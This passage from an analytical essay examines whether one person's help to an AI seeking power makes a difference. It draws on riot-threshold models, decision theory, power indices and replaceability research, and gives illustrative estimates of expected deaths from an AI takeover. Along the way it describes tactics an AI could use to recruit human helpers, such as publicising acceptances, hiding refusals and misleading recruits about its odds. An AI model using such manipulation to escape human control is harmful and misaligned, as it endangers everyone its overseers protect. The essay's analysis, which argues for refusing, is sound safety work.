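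The first crowd has one person at each joining point from 0 to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person at 1, the two of them bring in the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. Now suppose we replace the person at 1 with someone whose joining point is 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends. The two crowds have 99 of their 100 people in common, but newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

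Suppose the 100 people are technicians who can see one another's decisions, and the AI needs 50 of them. The first joins unprompted, the second joins after seeing one person join, the third after seeing two, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the other 99 choices were fixed, nobody would be pivotal. But if the technician who was waiting for 30 others had refused, the chain would have stopped at 30 helpers and the AI would have failed. The same is true of each of the first 50 to join, so the excuse is false for them and true only for the last 50.

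A technician would find it hard to know which group he was in, or whether there was a chain at all. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose joining point is *x* or lower, and a share *r* have already joined, then *F*(*r*) will have joined by the next round. The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 potential rioters whose joining points follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people riot. Just above that figure, nearly all of them do, even though the average joining point is still 25.

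Long chains also break easily. Granovetter considered a city where each joining point from 0% to 99% is shared by 1% of people, and where crowds of 100 form at random. About half of these crowds would produce one rioter or none, because nobody is willing to start or nobody is willing to follow. In computer simulations where people paid more attention to their friends, the most common result for the first crowd was a single rioter. So an engineer can't assume that his refusal would stop dozens of other people.

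Friendship can also get more people to join after a chain has stalled. Suppose a man will riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of the 100 people are rioting. If he counts everyone equally, he stays out. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and he counts each friend twice, he gets 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. An engineer's choice likewise has more influence among people who know him.

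All this requires people to see what others do, and someone secretly helping an AI would try to prevent that.

### One large player and many small ones

A well-placed person may influence others more than his share of the work would suggest. In *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, named after the financier George Soros, Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004) studied this with a model of currency crises.

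In the model, traders decide whether to bet against a currency whose exchange rate the government has fixed. The currency collapses if the share of the traders' money bet against it at least equals the currency's strength, a number that usually lies between 0 and 1. A successful bet pays 1, and betting costs a smaller amount, *t*, whether or not the bet succeeds. Each trader has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the currency's strength. Defectors would be in a similar position if the AI paid them only after winning and the authorities punished them if the AI lost.

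When *t* is 0.4 and everyone's estimates are very accurate, a market of only small traders brings down any currency whose strength is below 1 − *t*, or 0.6. If one trader has a share λ of all the money and a much better estimate than anyone else's, the limit rises to 1 − *t* + λ*t*, which is 0.8 when he has half the money. A currency of strength 0.7 then collapses, although his half of the money could not have broken it alone and the small traders would not have tried without him. His presence makes them more willing to try, even though they choose without seeing what he does. If his estimate is much worse than theirs, having half the money raises the limit only to about 0.67, and having less than 40% does not raise it at all.

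His influence grows if he moves first and everyone can see his choice. When he is much better informed than the small traders, they ignore their own estimates and copy him, however much money he has. When he is poorly informed, only his money matters, but a visible choice still has a large effect. The small traders will help bring down currencies of strength up to 0.8 if he bets, but only up to 0.3 if he holds back. The lower limit is half the limit in a market without him, so seeing him hold back makes them more cautious than his absence would.

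A head of security who knows a lot about the AI could have the same effect on junior staff. They may conclude that the AI is going to win if they learn that he has accepted its offer, or that it can be beaten if he openly refuses. If he accepts secretly, the AI gains only his own help, so it has a reason to publicise when well-informed people accept and to hide when they refuse.

The model assumes that the large trader wants the currency to fall. Corsetti and colleagues note that an investor who would prefer no attack, but would join one that looked likely to succeed, makes attacks less likely rather than more. The engineer, who would rather the AI lost, is like that investor. The evidence from real markets is mixed. One official study group could not agree on whether large traders played a pivotal part in the Asian crisis, and an earlier International Monetary Fund study concluded that hedge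 funds followed other investors rather than leading them.

### Tullock's paradox

The economist Gordon Tullock doubted that ordinary people had much effect on uprisings. In *The paradox of revolution* (1971), he applied to them the reasoning that Downs had applied to elections. According to Shadmehr's summary in *Protest Puzzles*, taking part requires sacrifice, one person's effect in a large society is negligible, and everyone shares the benefit of success. This implies that revolutions should not happen, but they do.

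The engineer could say the same about refusing the AI's offer, but Tullock's conclusion supports him less than the premise does. According to *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte, 2015), Tullock thought the threat to a dictator came mainly from high officials, who are few, have real influence and can expect posts in the next government. An engineer who controls the shutdown procedure is more like one of these officials than like an ordinary member of a crowd.

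Apolte argues that Tullock overlooked unplanned uprisings. When showing disloyalty carries little risk, a few people do it for the satisfaction. Each new dissenter makes punishment seem less likely, so others follow. Kuran (1989) used a similar model to explain why revolutions that look inevitable afterwards surprise even their leaders. But Apolte agrees with Tullock that how badly a government treats its people does not predict whether they will overthrow it. Granovetter's two crowds also had almost the same grievances, but they behaved very differently.

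Shadmehr accepts Tullock's premises and adds that people care about one another. A citizen who is undecided about protesting and has no idea how many of the *N* others will protest treats every number from 0 to *N* as equally likely. Only one of those numbers makes him pivotal, so his chance of being pivotal is 1 in *N* + 1. This chance shrinks as society grows, but the total benefit to other people grows, as in Gelman's argument for voting. Some people who give even a small fixed weight to each other person's benefit will therefore accept a personal loss to protest in a very large society.

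One person's choice can also lead others to do the opposite. Shadmehr cites an experiment by Cantoni and colleagues (2018) in Hong Kong, in which potential protesters who learned that others were more likely to protest became less likely to do so themselves. In Shadmehr's explanation, people leave the work to others when a modest turnout is enough, but join in when success needs a large share of the population. So if a few refusals would defeat the AI, the engineer's public refusal might persuade a colleague that it was safe to take the money. If most people had to refuse, the engineer's refusal would be more likely to encourage him to refuse too.

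### Choices that match without any contact

People who choose in isolation can't influence one another, but their choices may still match. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* compares two theories of how a rational person should choose in this situation.

On causal decision theory, a person judges an act by what would happen if he did it. On evidential decision theory, he judges it by how likely each result is, given that he does it:

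value of an act = sum over all results of (value of the result × probability of the result given the act)

The evidential theorist in effect asks which choice he would be happiest to learn that he had made.

Evidential and causal decision theory give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous. A transparent box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. A being whose predictions have always been right put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. An evidential theorist takes only the closed box, because people who do that almost always find the million. A causal theorist takes both, because the million is already there or not, and taking both gets him $1,000 more either way.

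Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The One-Boxer Argument for Voting* adapts Newcomb's problem by replacing the million dollars with a president. The closed box contains the voter's preferred candidate if the being predicted that he would take only that box, and the rival otherwise. In the real-life version, a voter knows that his candidate tends to win when he votes, though not because he votes. According to evidential decision theory, he should vote if he cares enough about the result, even if he has no chance of being pivotal.

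The essay concedes that this gives almost nobody a justification for voting, because very few people have good reason to think their own votes predict the result. A lazy but well-informed partisan may be an exception, because if even he has voted, his candidate's keener supporters probably have too. The engineer may be in a similar position. If he is harder to bribe than most people and still accepts, he has strong evidence that the others have accepted too.

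*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* makes a broader case. Suppose a forecast gives the better candidate 56% to 64% of the vote in New Jersey. One more vote there will not change who wins, but someone who votes for the candidate there resembles many of the candidate's supporters in closer states, so her decision to vote is a sign that they are voting too.

Even a weak correlation between two people's choices can be enough to change what an evidential theorist does. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma by the philosopher David Lewis, two people choose separately whether to betray each other. Each gets $1,000 for betraying, and each gets $1 million if the other stays loyal. An evidential theorist stays loyal if the chance that they choose alike is above 50.05%, while a causal theorist betrays whatever that chance is.

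### The voter's illusion

People seem to treat their own choices as evidence about others. Those who behave in a certain way tend to think the behaviour is more common than other people think it is. This could have several causes, such as mixing mostly with people like themselves. But *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites research in which people judged a group's behaviour more accurately after considering what they would do themselves, so inferring others' choices from one's own has some value.

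In 1984 the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky asked students to imagine supporting a party in an election. Some read that the result would depend on how many of each party's supporters turned out, and others that it would depend on voters with no party. A single vote had the same causal effect in both versions, but only the first let a supporter take his own vote as a sign that people like him were voting and that his party would win. Students who read the first version were more likely to say they would vote.

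Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. The students were imagining an election, and their answers show how people reason but don't settle whether that reasoning is right. But the finding suggests that an AI could gain by telling the engineer that he is unlike everyone else it has approached, because he would then no longer see his own refusal as a sign that others were refusing.

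### Evidence is not an effect

Causal theorists object that an act can be a sign of a good outcome without causing it. People leave their umbrellas at home more often on dry days, but leaving an umbrella at home doesn't keep the rain away. If the other engineers have already accepted, this engineer's refusal won't change their minds, so he gives up the reward and the AI still wins.

An evidential theorist can accept what the causal theorist says about umbrellas. Someone who has looked at the forecast learns nothing more about the weather from his own decision to leave the umbrella behind. On the evidential theory, a correlation matters only if it remains after he has considered everything else he knows. The engineer may have no forecast of what people like him will do, so he may still learn something about their choices from his own.

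Evidential theorists also ask causal theorists, "why ain'cha rich?", since players who take only the closed box leave with far more money. Lewis replied that those who take both boxes had worse opportunities and made the best of them. This reply is harder to accept when no outside being fills the boxes. If a thousand engineers reason causally and accept the offer, they bring about the victory each wanted to avoid. A causal theorist can answer that they should have bound themselves to refuse beforehand, when a pledge could still influence people, and still hold that a person alone with the offer, who cannot affect anyone, has no reason to refuse.

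The evidential theory has an awkward result of its own. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* accepts that someone who always turns out to have voted for the loser should vote for the worse candidate. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose choices were always the opposite of his colleagues' should help the AI, because his helping would be evidence that they had refused. This can't apply to most people, since most people can't choose the opposite of what most others choose.

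Philosophers have not settled the dispute. If the evidential theorists are right, the engineer may have a reason to refuse even if his first premise is true. His help would not change who wins, but his decision to help would be evidence that the wrong side will win.

### A thousand similar engineers

Suppose 1,000 people with similar jobs and training secretly receive the same offer, and the AI needs 100 of them. The engineer is one of the 1,000. Before deciding, he thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of accepting, so he expects the AI to have about five times as many helpers as it needs. How much his own choice tells him depends on how sure he is of that 50%:

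- With no correlation, he knows that the acceptance rate is exactly 50%, so his own choice tells him nothing.
- With a weak correlation, he began with no idea of the rate, but has since learned that three out of six similar people outside the group accepted.
- With a strong correlation, he has no idea of the rate, and every figure from 0% to 100% seems equally likely.

| | No correlation | Weak | Strong |
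|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given colleague accepts, if he accepts | 50% | 56% | 67% |
| The same chance, if he refuses | 50% | 44% | 33% |
| Chance that the AI wins, if he accepts | Almost 100% | 99.96% | 99.0% |
| Chance that the AI wins, if he refuses | Almost 100% | 99.48% | 81.0% |
| Difference, which an evidential theorist uses | Almost zero | 0.48 points | 18 points |
| Chance that he is pivotal, which a causal theorist uses | Almost zero | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 1,000 |

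As before, the engineer stands to gain $1 million and lose $10 million, so if he is self-interested, he should refuse only if the figure he uses is above ten percentage points. With a strong correlation, his expected loss is $1.8 million on the evidential theory, so he refuses, and $10,000 on the causal theory, so he accepts. With a weak correlation, the expected losses are about $48,000 and $1,000, so he accepts on either theory.

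A public-spirited engineer should refuse in both of these cases even if he is a causal theorist. If the AI's victory would harm eight billion people, his help harms an expected eight million when the correlation is strong and about 830,000 when it is weak. The correlation arises because he doesn't know the acceptance rate, which also means he can't rule out that exactly 99 others will accept. The excuse works on both theories only when he is certain that the rate is 50%.

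The theories disagree most when the correlation is perfect. If all 1,000 people always decide alike, the AI gets either 1,000 helpers or none. It wins if the engineer accepts and loses if he refuses, yet he is never pivotal, because the number of others who accept is never 99.

Real correlations may be much weaker than in the strong case. Learning about six other people's decisions cut the difference from 18 points to about half a point. The engineer may also notice how tempted he is before he decides, and he would already learn from that feeling most of what he could learn from his choice. In reply to a similar objection, *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* argues that information about other people can also strengthen a correlation, for example by showing that they weigh the same considerations. But few of the thousand will have examined the excuse as closely as he has. If he refuses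 because of that examination, his refusal is weak evidence about people who never examined the excuse.

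## Evidence on how much one skilled or well-placed person changes

The thousand engineers controlled equal shares of what the AI needed, and so did the five committee members. Real helpers differ in what they control and how skilled they are. Someone with a small share can matter as much as someone with a large one, and someone with rare skills can still be easy to replace.

### Why a small share can carry as much power as a large one

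Suppose three people control 100 groups of servers between them, and the AI needs 51 groups to win. A, who runs the data centre, controls 50. Her deputy, B, controls 49, and a technician, C, controls one. C's help is worth as much to the AI as B's. B and C have only 50 groups between them, so the AI can't win without A, and once it has A's help, either of the others gives it enough groups to win.

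Two indices express this in numbers. The American lawyer John Banzhaf gave his name to the first, although Lionel Penrose had worked it out in 1946. It takes every combination of people who could give the AI enough servers, and counts those whose withdrawal would leave it short:

- A and B supply 99 groups, and the AI needs both of them.
- A and C supply 51, and it again needs both.
- All three supply 100, and it needs only A.

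That makes five critical places. A fills three of them and B and C one each, so their scores are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published the other index in 1954. In their model, people join one at a time, and whoever brings the total to 51 gets the credit.

| Order of joining | Who brings the total to 51 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
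| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A gets the credit in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the scores are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

Each index reflects a person's probability of being pivotal, as estimated by someone who knows very little about the others. If each of the other two is as likely to help as to refuse, A is pivotal 75% of the time and B and C 25% each. These figures add up to 125% because two people can be pivotal at once, and scaling them down to 100% gives Banzhaf's scores. The Shapley–Shubik scores are the pivot probabilities for someone who thinks the other two are equally willing to help but has no idea how willing. A person who knows more about his colleagues should use that knowledge. If B thinks A is 95% likely to help and C only 10%, he has an 85.5% chance of being pivotal, because he is pivotal whenever A helps and C doesn't. That is far higher than his Banzhaf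 score of 1/5 or his Shapley–Shubik score of 1/6.

The Shapley value applies the same averaging to any quantity, including the AI's chance of success. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance by itself and a 60% chance with a password that either of two engineers could supply. Whoever joins first adds 20 percentage points and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each engineer credit for 10. But an engineer's refusal would lower the AI's chance by 20 points if his colleague also refuses, and by nothing if his colleague helps. This division of credit may be a fair way to share a reward, but as Parfit's miners example showed, a person deciding what to do needs to know what his own choice would change.

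### Losing a leading scientist

The indices start from known weights, but nobody can look up how much a particular scientist or manager contributes. Comparing a star's colleagues with other people proves little, because able people seek each other out. Economists have therefore studied what happens when someone dies or leaves for reasons unrelated to the work.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Wang and Graff Zivin studied 112 eminent US life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. They drew the sample from a pool of about 10,000 scientists, roughly the top 5% of the field, who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or honours. The scientists who died were 57 on average and had published about 140 papers each.

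The researchers followed 5,267 of the stars' co-authors at American medical schools and compared nearly all of them with similar scientists whose star collaborators had not died. They counted papers, giving more weight to those in journals that other scientists often cite. After a star died, the co-authors' output fell by 8.2%. Their output of papers written without the star also fell, by 5.3%, so the loss was not limited to joint papers. This second decline became statistically significant only after three or four years and showed no sign of recovery.

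Azoulay and colleagues tried to find out what the co-authors had lost. The average co-author had not published with the star for nine years, and those with closer or more recent ties lost only slightly more, so the loss was not just that current teams were missing a member's skills. Co-authors of stars with good connections to government funding panels did no worse than others. But the loss was about 11% for co-authors of the most heavily cited stars, compared with 3% for the others. Among co-authors who worked on the topics closest to the star's, the estimates in the paper's tables imply a loss of about 17%, compared with 6% for the rest (the text gives 12.2%). Neither contrast is statistically strong, but both suggest that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas.

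A star had 47 of these co-authors on average, so a 5.3% fall in each one's independent work adds up to losing the independent work of about two and a half of them, in addition to the star's own papers. A leading researcher who helped an AI could likewise make dozens of other people more useful to it, including people who didn't know they were helping it.

These figures describe exceptional people, and the researchers thought that the deaths of ordinary co-authors would have smaller effects. They also warned that another group of collaborators may grow to replace one that shrinks, so science as a whole may not suffer the lasting loss that the star's co-authors do.

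Working at the same institution as a star seems to matter less than sharing his interests. In the American data, co-authors at the star's own institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Fabian Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) found a similar result when it studied the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists from German universities. The dismissals were political and did not depend on the state of a department's research, so Waldinger could compare the scientists who stayed in departments that had lost different numbers of colleagues. The data run from 1925 to 1938 and, according to an earlier version of the paper, cover physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Waldinger found no evidence that losing local colleagues, even very good ones, made those who stayed less productive. The departments also lost whatever the dismissed scientists would have discovered themselves, which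 this comparison does not measure.

### How long it takes to replace someone

Most helpers would not be stars. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) examines how firms cope without more ordinary workers. It uses German social security records to study about 34,000 firms with 3 to 30 full-time employees in which a full-time worker died unexpectedly. It excludes deaths of workers who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the previous five years, and matches each firm with a similar one where nobody died that year.

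The researchers compared staff numbers every July. If the firms had done nothing, they would have been 0.87 workers short on average at the first count after the death. This figure is below one because some of the workers who died would have left anyway. The firms were actually 0.34 workers short at the first count and 0.12 short at the second. From the third count on, the gap was too small to detect.

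The firm's difficulties continued after it filled the post. The dead worker's colleagues earned an average of €187 more in the following year, an increase of less than 1%, and became slightly more likely to stay. Firms that could easily hire someone just as good would have had no reason to pay more to keep their existing workers. Jäger and colleagues used a model of these reactions to estimate that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of his annual salary. Estimates based on surveys of firms' recruitment and training spending are usually about a month's pay.

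The higher estimates depend on the model. The researchers also had no suitable data on revenue or productivity, so they could not check whether the new workers did the job as well as the people they replaced. The effect also varied with the job. When a manager died, the wages of colleagues in other occupations fell, perhaps because their work had depended on the manager's. There were too few such deaths for a precise estimate.

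So "someone else would do it" fairly describes a small German firm two or three years after a death, but it describes the first few months poorly. An AI that needs a cooling system repaired this week can't wait for a newcomer to learn the job. But unlike these firms, it may not have to recruit from outside. If three technicians on the same shift already know the system, it can turn to the next one within minutes.

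### Leaders and the checks on them

National leaders have more influence than almost anyone else, but that influence is hard to measure. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that coups are less likely when an economy is growing well, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. A change of leader may therefore result from a change in growth rather than cause it.

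In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) looked at leaders who died in office from accidents or natural causes, because the timing of these deaths was unlikely to depend on the economy. They found that economic growth shifted after the deaths, which means it matters who leads a country. A leader whose quality was one standard deviation above average added about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints.

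A successor always takes over when a leader dies, so this method measures the difference between two leaders rather than the effect of having no leader. In the notation used earlier for replaceability, it estimates *e* − *s*, the difference between a person and their substitute, which can be large even when the substitute is certain to step in.

Even when there is evidence that leaders matter, it can be hard to tell which ones do. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution separately and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. The engineer may likewise have good evidence that people in jobs like his affect an AI's chances, yet be unable to tell whether he does. That is a reason to use the average for people in his position rather than assume that his own contribution is zero.

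He can also ask what constrains him. If he can edit the shutdown procedure alone and nobody checks it, his position resembles the autocrat's. If two colleagues have to approve every change, the AI gains much less from recruiting him, unless it has recruited them too.

### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who had found refuge in Britain. During the Second World War he worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, and Fuchs confessed the following year. According to The Spectator's *How Klaus Fuchs’s treachery may have averted Armageddon*, he justified himself by saying that the science was too important to belong to one faction; he never claimed that his help was useless.

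Most estimates of Klaus Fuchs's effect measure how many months or years he saved the Soviets. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* mentions an estimate of six months to two years. The Nuclear Museum refers to experts who think it was one to two years, and History Revealed's *Klaus Fuchs* gives two years as a conservative figure. The Soviet physicist Flerov, whose interview appears in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), thought it was one or two years at most.

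These figures do not all measure the same thing. Flerov was describing what Fuchs and other spies had supplied together. If another spy had passed on some of the same information, removing Fuchs alone would have delayed the Soviets less than removing all the spies.

The time saved also depends on which part of the work took longest. Flerov stressed that Soviet scientists had to produce the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium themselves. A stolen design saved them time only if their own design would have been finished last, after the plutonium was ready, and then it saved the time they would have spent waiting for it.

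Some of the witnesses also had reputations to defend. In the 1990s, according to History Today, former Soviet intelligence officers claimed that their information was behind the project's success. The scientists were furious and published the secret record to show what they had achieved. They agreed that the spies had saved them from following false trails, but said they still had to solve many questions themselves.

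Nobody knows when the Soviets would have built an atomic bomb without spies. In 1946 the Central Intelligence Group, which became the CIA the following year, estimated that they might have one between 1950 and 1953. The group was forecasting what the Soviets would do, not what they would have done without help from spies whom nobody had yet caught. So the gap between those dates and the actual one, a few months to about four years, doesn't measure how much time the spies saved.

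Frank Close, who wrote a book about Fuchs, takes a stronger view. According to The Spectator, he judges that the information Fuchs betrayed formed the basis of the Soviet project. Close could be right even if Fuchs saved the Soviets only a year, because a project can be based on stolen information and still have another way to reach the same result, as in the earlier cases of pre-emption.

Fuchs probably helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner, but it would probably have built one without him. History Today calls the difference insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted for decades. But a year's delay could have mattered a great deal, because the Korean War began ten months after the first Soviet test. If the test had come in 1951 instead, Stalin would have had no bomb when he decided whether to support the North Korean invasion. He might still have supported it.

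Time could matter in the same way in a conflict with an AI. Suppose that people have a 20% chance in any given year of finding a way to stop the AI permanently, and that the engineer's help brings its victory forward by a week. Losing that week lowers their chance of stopping it by about 0.4 percentage points. If the AI's victory would harm all eight billion people, his help harms more than 30 million of them in expectation, even though the AI would probably have won a week later without him.

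### Discoveries that several people make

The Soviet scientists could have managed without Fuchs because they could work out what another group of physicists had already worked out. The American sociologist Robert Merton thought this was normal in science. In 1961 he reported on a study he and Elinor Barber had done of 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton argued that many other discoveries have only one name attached because the rivals gave up when they saw the result in print.

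Merton thought great scientists were important. The physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that others also made independently, and it took 30 other people to make the same discoveries between them. On Merton's account, a genius does the work of many able people and could be replaced only by many of them. This fits the evidence on star scientists, whose collaborators kept working after the star died but did less.

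A list of discoveries that several people made independently can't show how often a second discoverer would have turned up, since it leaves out the cases where nobody did. It also doesn't show how long the world would have waited for a discovery without the first person to make it. In 1900 three botanists announced that they had independently arrived at Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, 34 years after he published them.

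How much the loss of one researcher delays a discovery depends largely on how many others are pursuing it. Suppose that a team working alone would take ten years on average to find a new method, and that its chance of succeeding in any given month stays the same however long it has been trying. If ten such teams are competing, one of them finds the method after a year on average, and removing a team adds only about six weeks. With two teams, the average is five years, and removing one adds another five. A researcher in a crowded field therefore has much more reason to claim to be easy to replace than one of the only two people who understand a problem.

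Merton's evidence is about ideas, which anyone with the right training might reach, so it has little bearing on access. Several programmers might independently find the same way to make an AI run faster, but that wouldn't give any of them the engineer's authority to change the shutdown procedure. The AI would have to recruit someone who had that authority, steal it or find a way around it.

### What companies pay for AI researchers

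Competition for AI researchers has shown how much companies will pay for one person's ability. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta, then accepted about $250 million after meeting its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta disputed that description.

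An employer's offer can show how much the employer thinks a person adds, as the AI's offer to the engineer may. If a company believes that winning the race to build advanced AI is worth $1 trillion, and it pays $250 million for one researcher, it must think he raises its chance of winning by at least 1 in 4,000.

But the price of a researcher also depends on who else is bidding. Meta's reported offer to Deitke doubled without any change in his abilities. When several companies guess what a researcher is worth, the one that guesses highest usually hires them, and it may well have guessed too high. Reported pay figures can also include shares whose value depends on the company's success and how long the researcher stays.

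A company may also pay to keep someone away from a rival. If two companies are level and one researcher could put either a month ahead, both will bid heavily for him, even though the technology may arrive no sooner whichever company hires him. His pay would then exaggerate how much he speeds up AI progress overall, but not how much he would matter in a conflict between an AI and humanity, because defecting to the AI would weaken the human side as well as strengthen the AI.

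High pay can reflect the equipment a person works with as much as his talent. A company that spends $50 billion a year on computing could justify paying a researcher $100 million if he made that computing 0.2% more efficient. The same researcher would be worth far less to a university with a few hundred processors. Pay in 2025 is also weak evidence of how much one researcher would matter in a later conflict, when AI systems might do most of the research.

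Pay can also greatly understate what someone could do for an AI. The German evidence suggests that firms often pay workers less than it would cost to lose them, and no salary reflects the harm a worker could do to outsiders. A night guard at a data centre might earn $40,000 a year because thousands of people could do his job, but he may be the only person there on the night an AI needs someone to open a door.

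## Estimating one person's contribution to an AI's success

A night guard and a head of security can both put a rough number on what their help would add to an AI's chance of winning. The arithmetic takes one line:

*m* = *s* × *g* × (1 − *ρ*) + *e*

As before, *m* is the person's marginal contribution. The chance that the outcome is still open and turns on something he can do is *s*. If it does, *g* is the amount by which his help raises the AI's chance of success when nobody else supplies it. The Greek letter *ρ* (rho) is the chance that a substitute, human or machine, would supply the same help in time, and *e* is what his act adds through its effect on other people. (The letters *s* and *e* meant something else in the formula for replaceability.)

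### Finding the inputs

To estimate their contribution, a person first has to define what the AI would be succeeding at, and by when. Suppose success means keeping one group of servers running through the night. An engineer who controls those servers might raise the AI's chance of success by 90 percentage points if he helps. If success means taking power from every human government, the same help might add less than one point. He would greatly overestimate the expected harm from his help if he multiplied the 90 points by the harm of a takeover.

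*s* differs from the AI's chance of losing, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI will win whatever he does and a 20% chance that it will lose whatever he does. In the remaining 10% of cases, the contest is close and his servers could affect the result, so *s* is 0.1. He has to estimate *s* without assuming that he will accept or refuse the offer. If the AI needs a known number of equal helpers, *s* is the pivot probability from the threshold formulas and *g* is 1.

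For most people *g* is much less than 1, because their help improves the AI's position without settling the result. The size of *g* depends on what the AI lacks. Saving the AI a day of work adds almost nothing if it has a month to spare, but could add a great deal if the authorities are about to cut the power.

The engineer can find *ρ* by multiplying the chance that a substitute would step in by how useful the substitute would be compared with him, as in the formula for replaceability. The estimate should describe the situation in which his help matters, which may not be an ordinary day. An AI with plenty of willing helpers seldom depends on any one of them, so if it does depend on the engineer, substitutes are probably scarce. A colleague might replace him 80% of the time in general but only 50% of the time in an emergency. Using the second figure makes his estimated contribution two and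 a half times as large.

The remaining term, *e*, is positive if other people follow his example and negative if his help alarms them into resisting. The formula compares helping with a quiet refusal. Someone who could also report the offer should estimate the effect of reporting separately, since it might be much larger.

### Three illustrative cases

The examples below involve three people who could help an AI take power. The errand worker does small paid jobs for it, which almost anyone could do. The senior engineer works at the data centre and has colleagues with similar access. The approver is one of a few people who must all agree before an AI system gets more authority. The inputs are unmeasured and only show how the method works, and *e* is zero throughout.

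| Person | *s* | *g* | *ρ* | Contribution | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errand worker | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 1 in 1 million | 4,000 |
| Senior engineer | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 4 million |
| Required approver | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.5% | 140 million |

In the engineer's case, there is a 10% chance that the outcome depends on help like his, and if it does, his help adds five percentage points to the AI's chance of success. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of half a point. Four times out of five, a colleague would have given the same help without him, so his own contribution is a fifth of that, or a tenth of a point.

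The last column relies on a guess in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* by Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety. It estimates that if AIs acting against their developers' intentions had seized effectively all power, the expected death toll would be about 50% of living people, or four billion, and the chance that everyone dies would be about 25%. These figures assume that an AI with even a slight concern for people might keep them alive, because doing so would take very few of its resources. But an AI might still kill many people to take over.

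The notes come with a disclaimer that they are low-effort and the topic is very speculative. One reader replied that he could not put the chance of an AI caring even a little about people above 10–15%, which would imply many more deaths. If an AI victory killed 25% or 90% of humanity on average instead of 50%, the engineer's figure would be two million or 7.2 million. Failed attempts might also kill people. If they killed 10% of humanity on average, a victory would add only 40 percentage points to the death toll, and every figure in the column would fall by a fifth.

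A self-interested person would instead compare the reward with his own expected loss. If the approver has $10 million at stake, his 3.5% contribution gives him an expected loss of $350,000, so he would still take a $1 million reward. He would refuse if he raised *s* from 0.1 to 0.3, because his contribution would then be 10.5% and his expected loss $1.05 million.

The errand worker's small figure depends on other people continuing to accept errands. If everyone on the platform refused together, *ρ* would cover only machines and people recruited elsewhere. So adding up a million workers' separate contributions doesn't show what they would achieve by refusing as a group.

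### Which input matters most

The approver's contribution is 35,000 times the errand worker's. The difference in *g* accounts for a factor of 500 and the difference in replaceability for a factor of 70. Because *s* is the same for both, it doesn't affect this ratio, but it affects the size of each contribution as much as the other factors do.

Some inputs are also easier to find out about than others. An engineer can learn what his servers do and who else has access to them. But to estimate *s*, he needs to know how the whole conflict is going, and the AI has strong reason to mislead him about that.

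Errors in *ρ* matter most when it is close to 1. If the errand worker revises his estimate from 0.99 to 0.999, his estimated contribution falls to a tenth of what it was. If the approver revises his from 0.3 to 0.2, his estimated contribution rises by only a seventh. Anyone who considers himself almost certain to be replaced should therefore check that belief first, while the approver should start with *s*.

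A single number doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the engineer thinks that *s* is between 0.01 and 0.3, that *g* is between 0.01 and 0.2, and that the chance of nobody replacing him is between 5% and 50%. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 0.0005%, and multiplying the three highest gives 3%, which is 6,000 times as much. Those extremes are unlikely, because all three values would have to be at the same end of their ranges.

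If he is 90% sure of each range and his errors are unrelated, his 90% range for the whole contribution is about 0.003% to 0.5%. This assumes that each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same factor. The middle value is about 0.04%, but the average is about 0.13% because the high possibilities pull it up. Expected deaths depend on the average, so he should use about five million deaths rather than 1.5 million. To report the estimate carefully, he would give the range, the average, and the input that accounts for most of the uncertainty, which here is *s*.

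METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, stated an uncertain estimate in this way in November 2026, after spending eleven weeks examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

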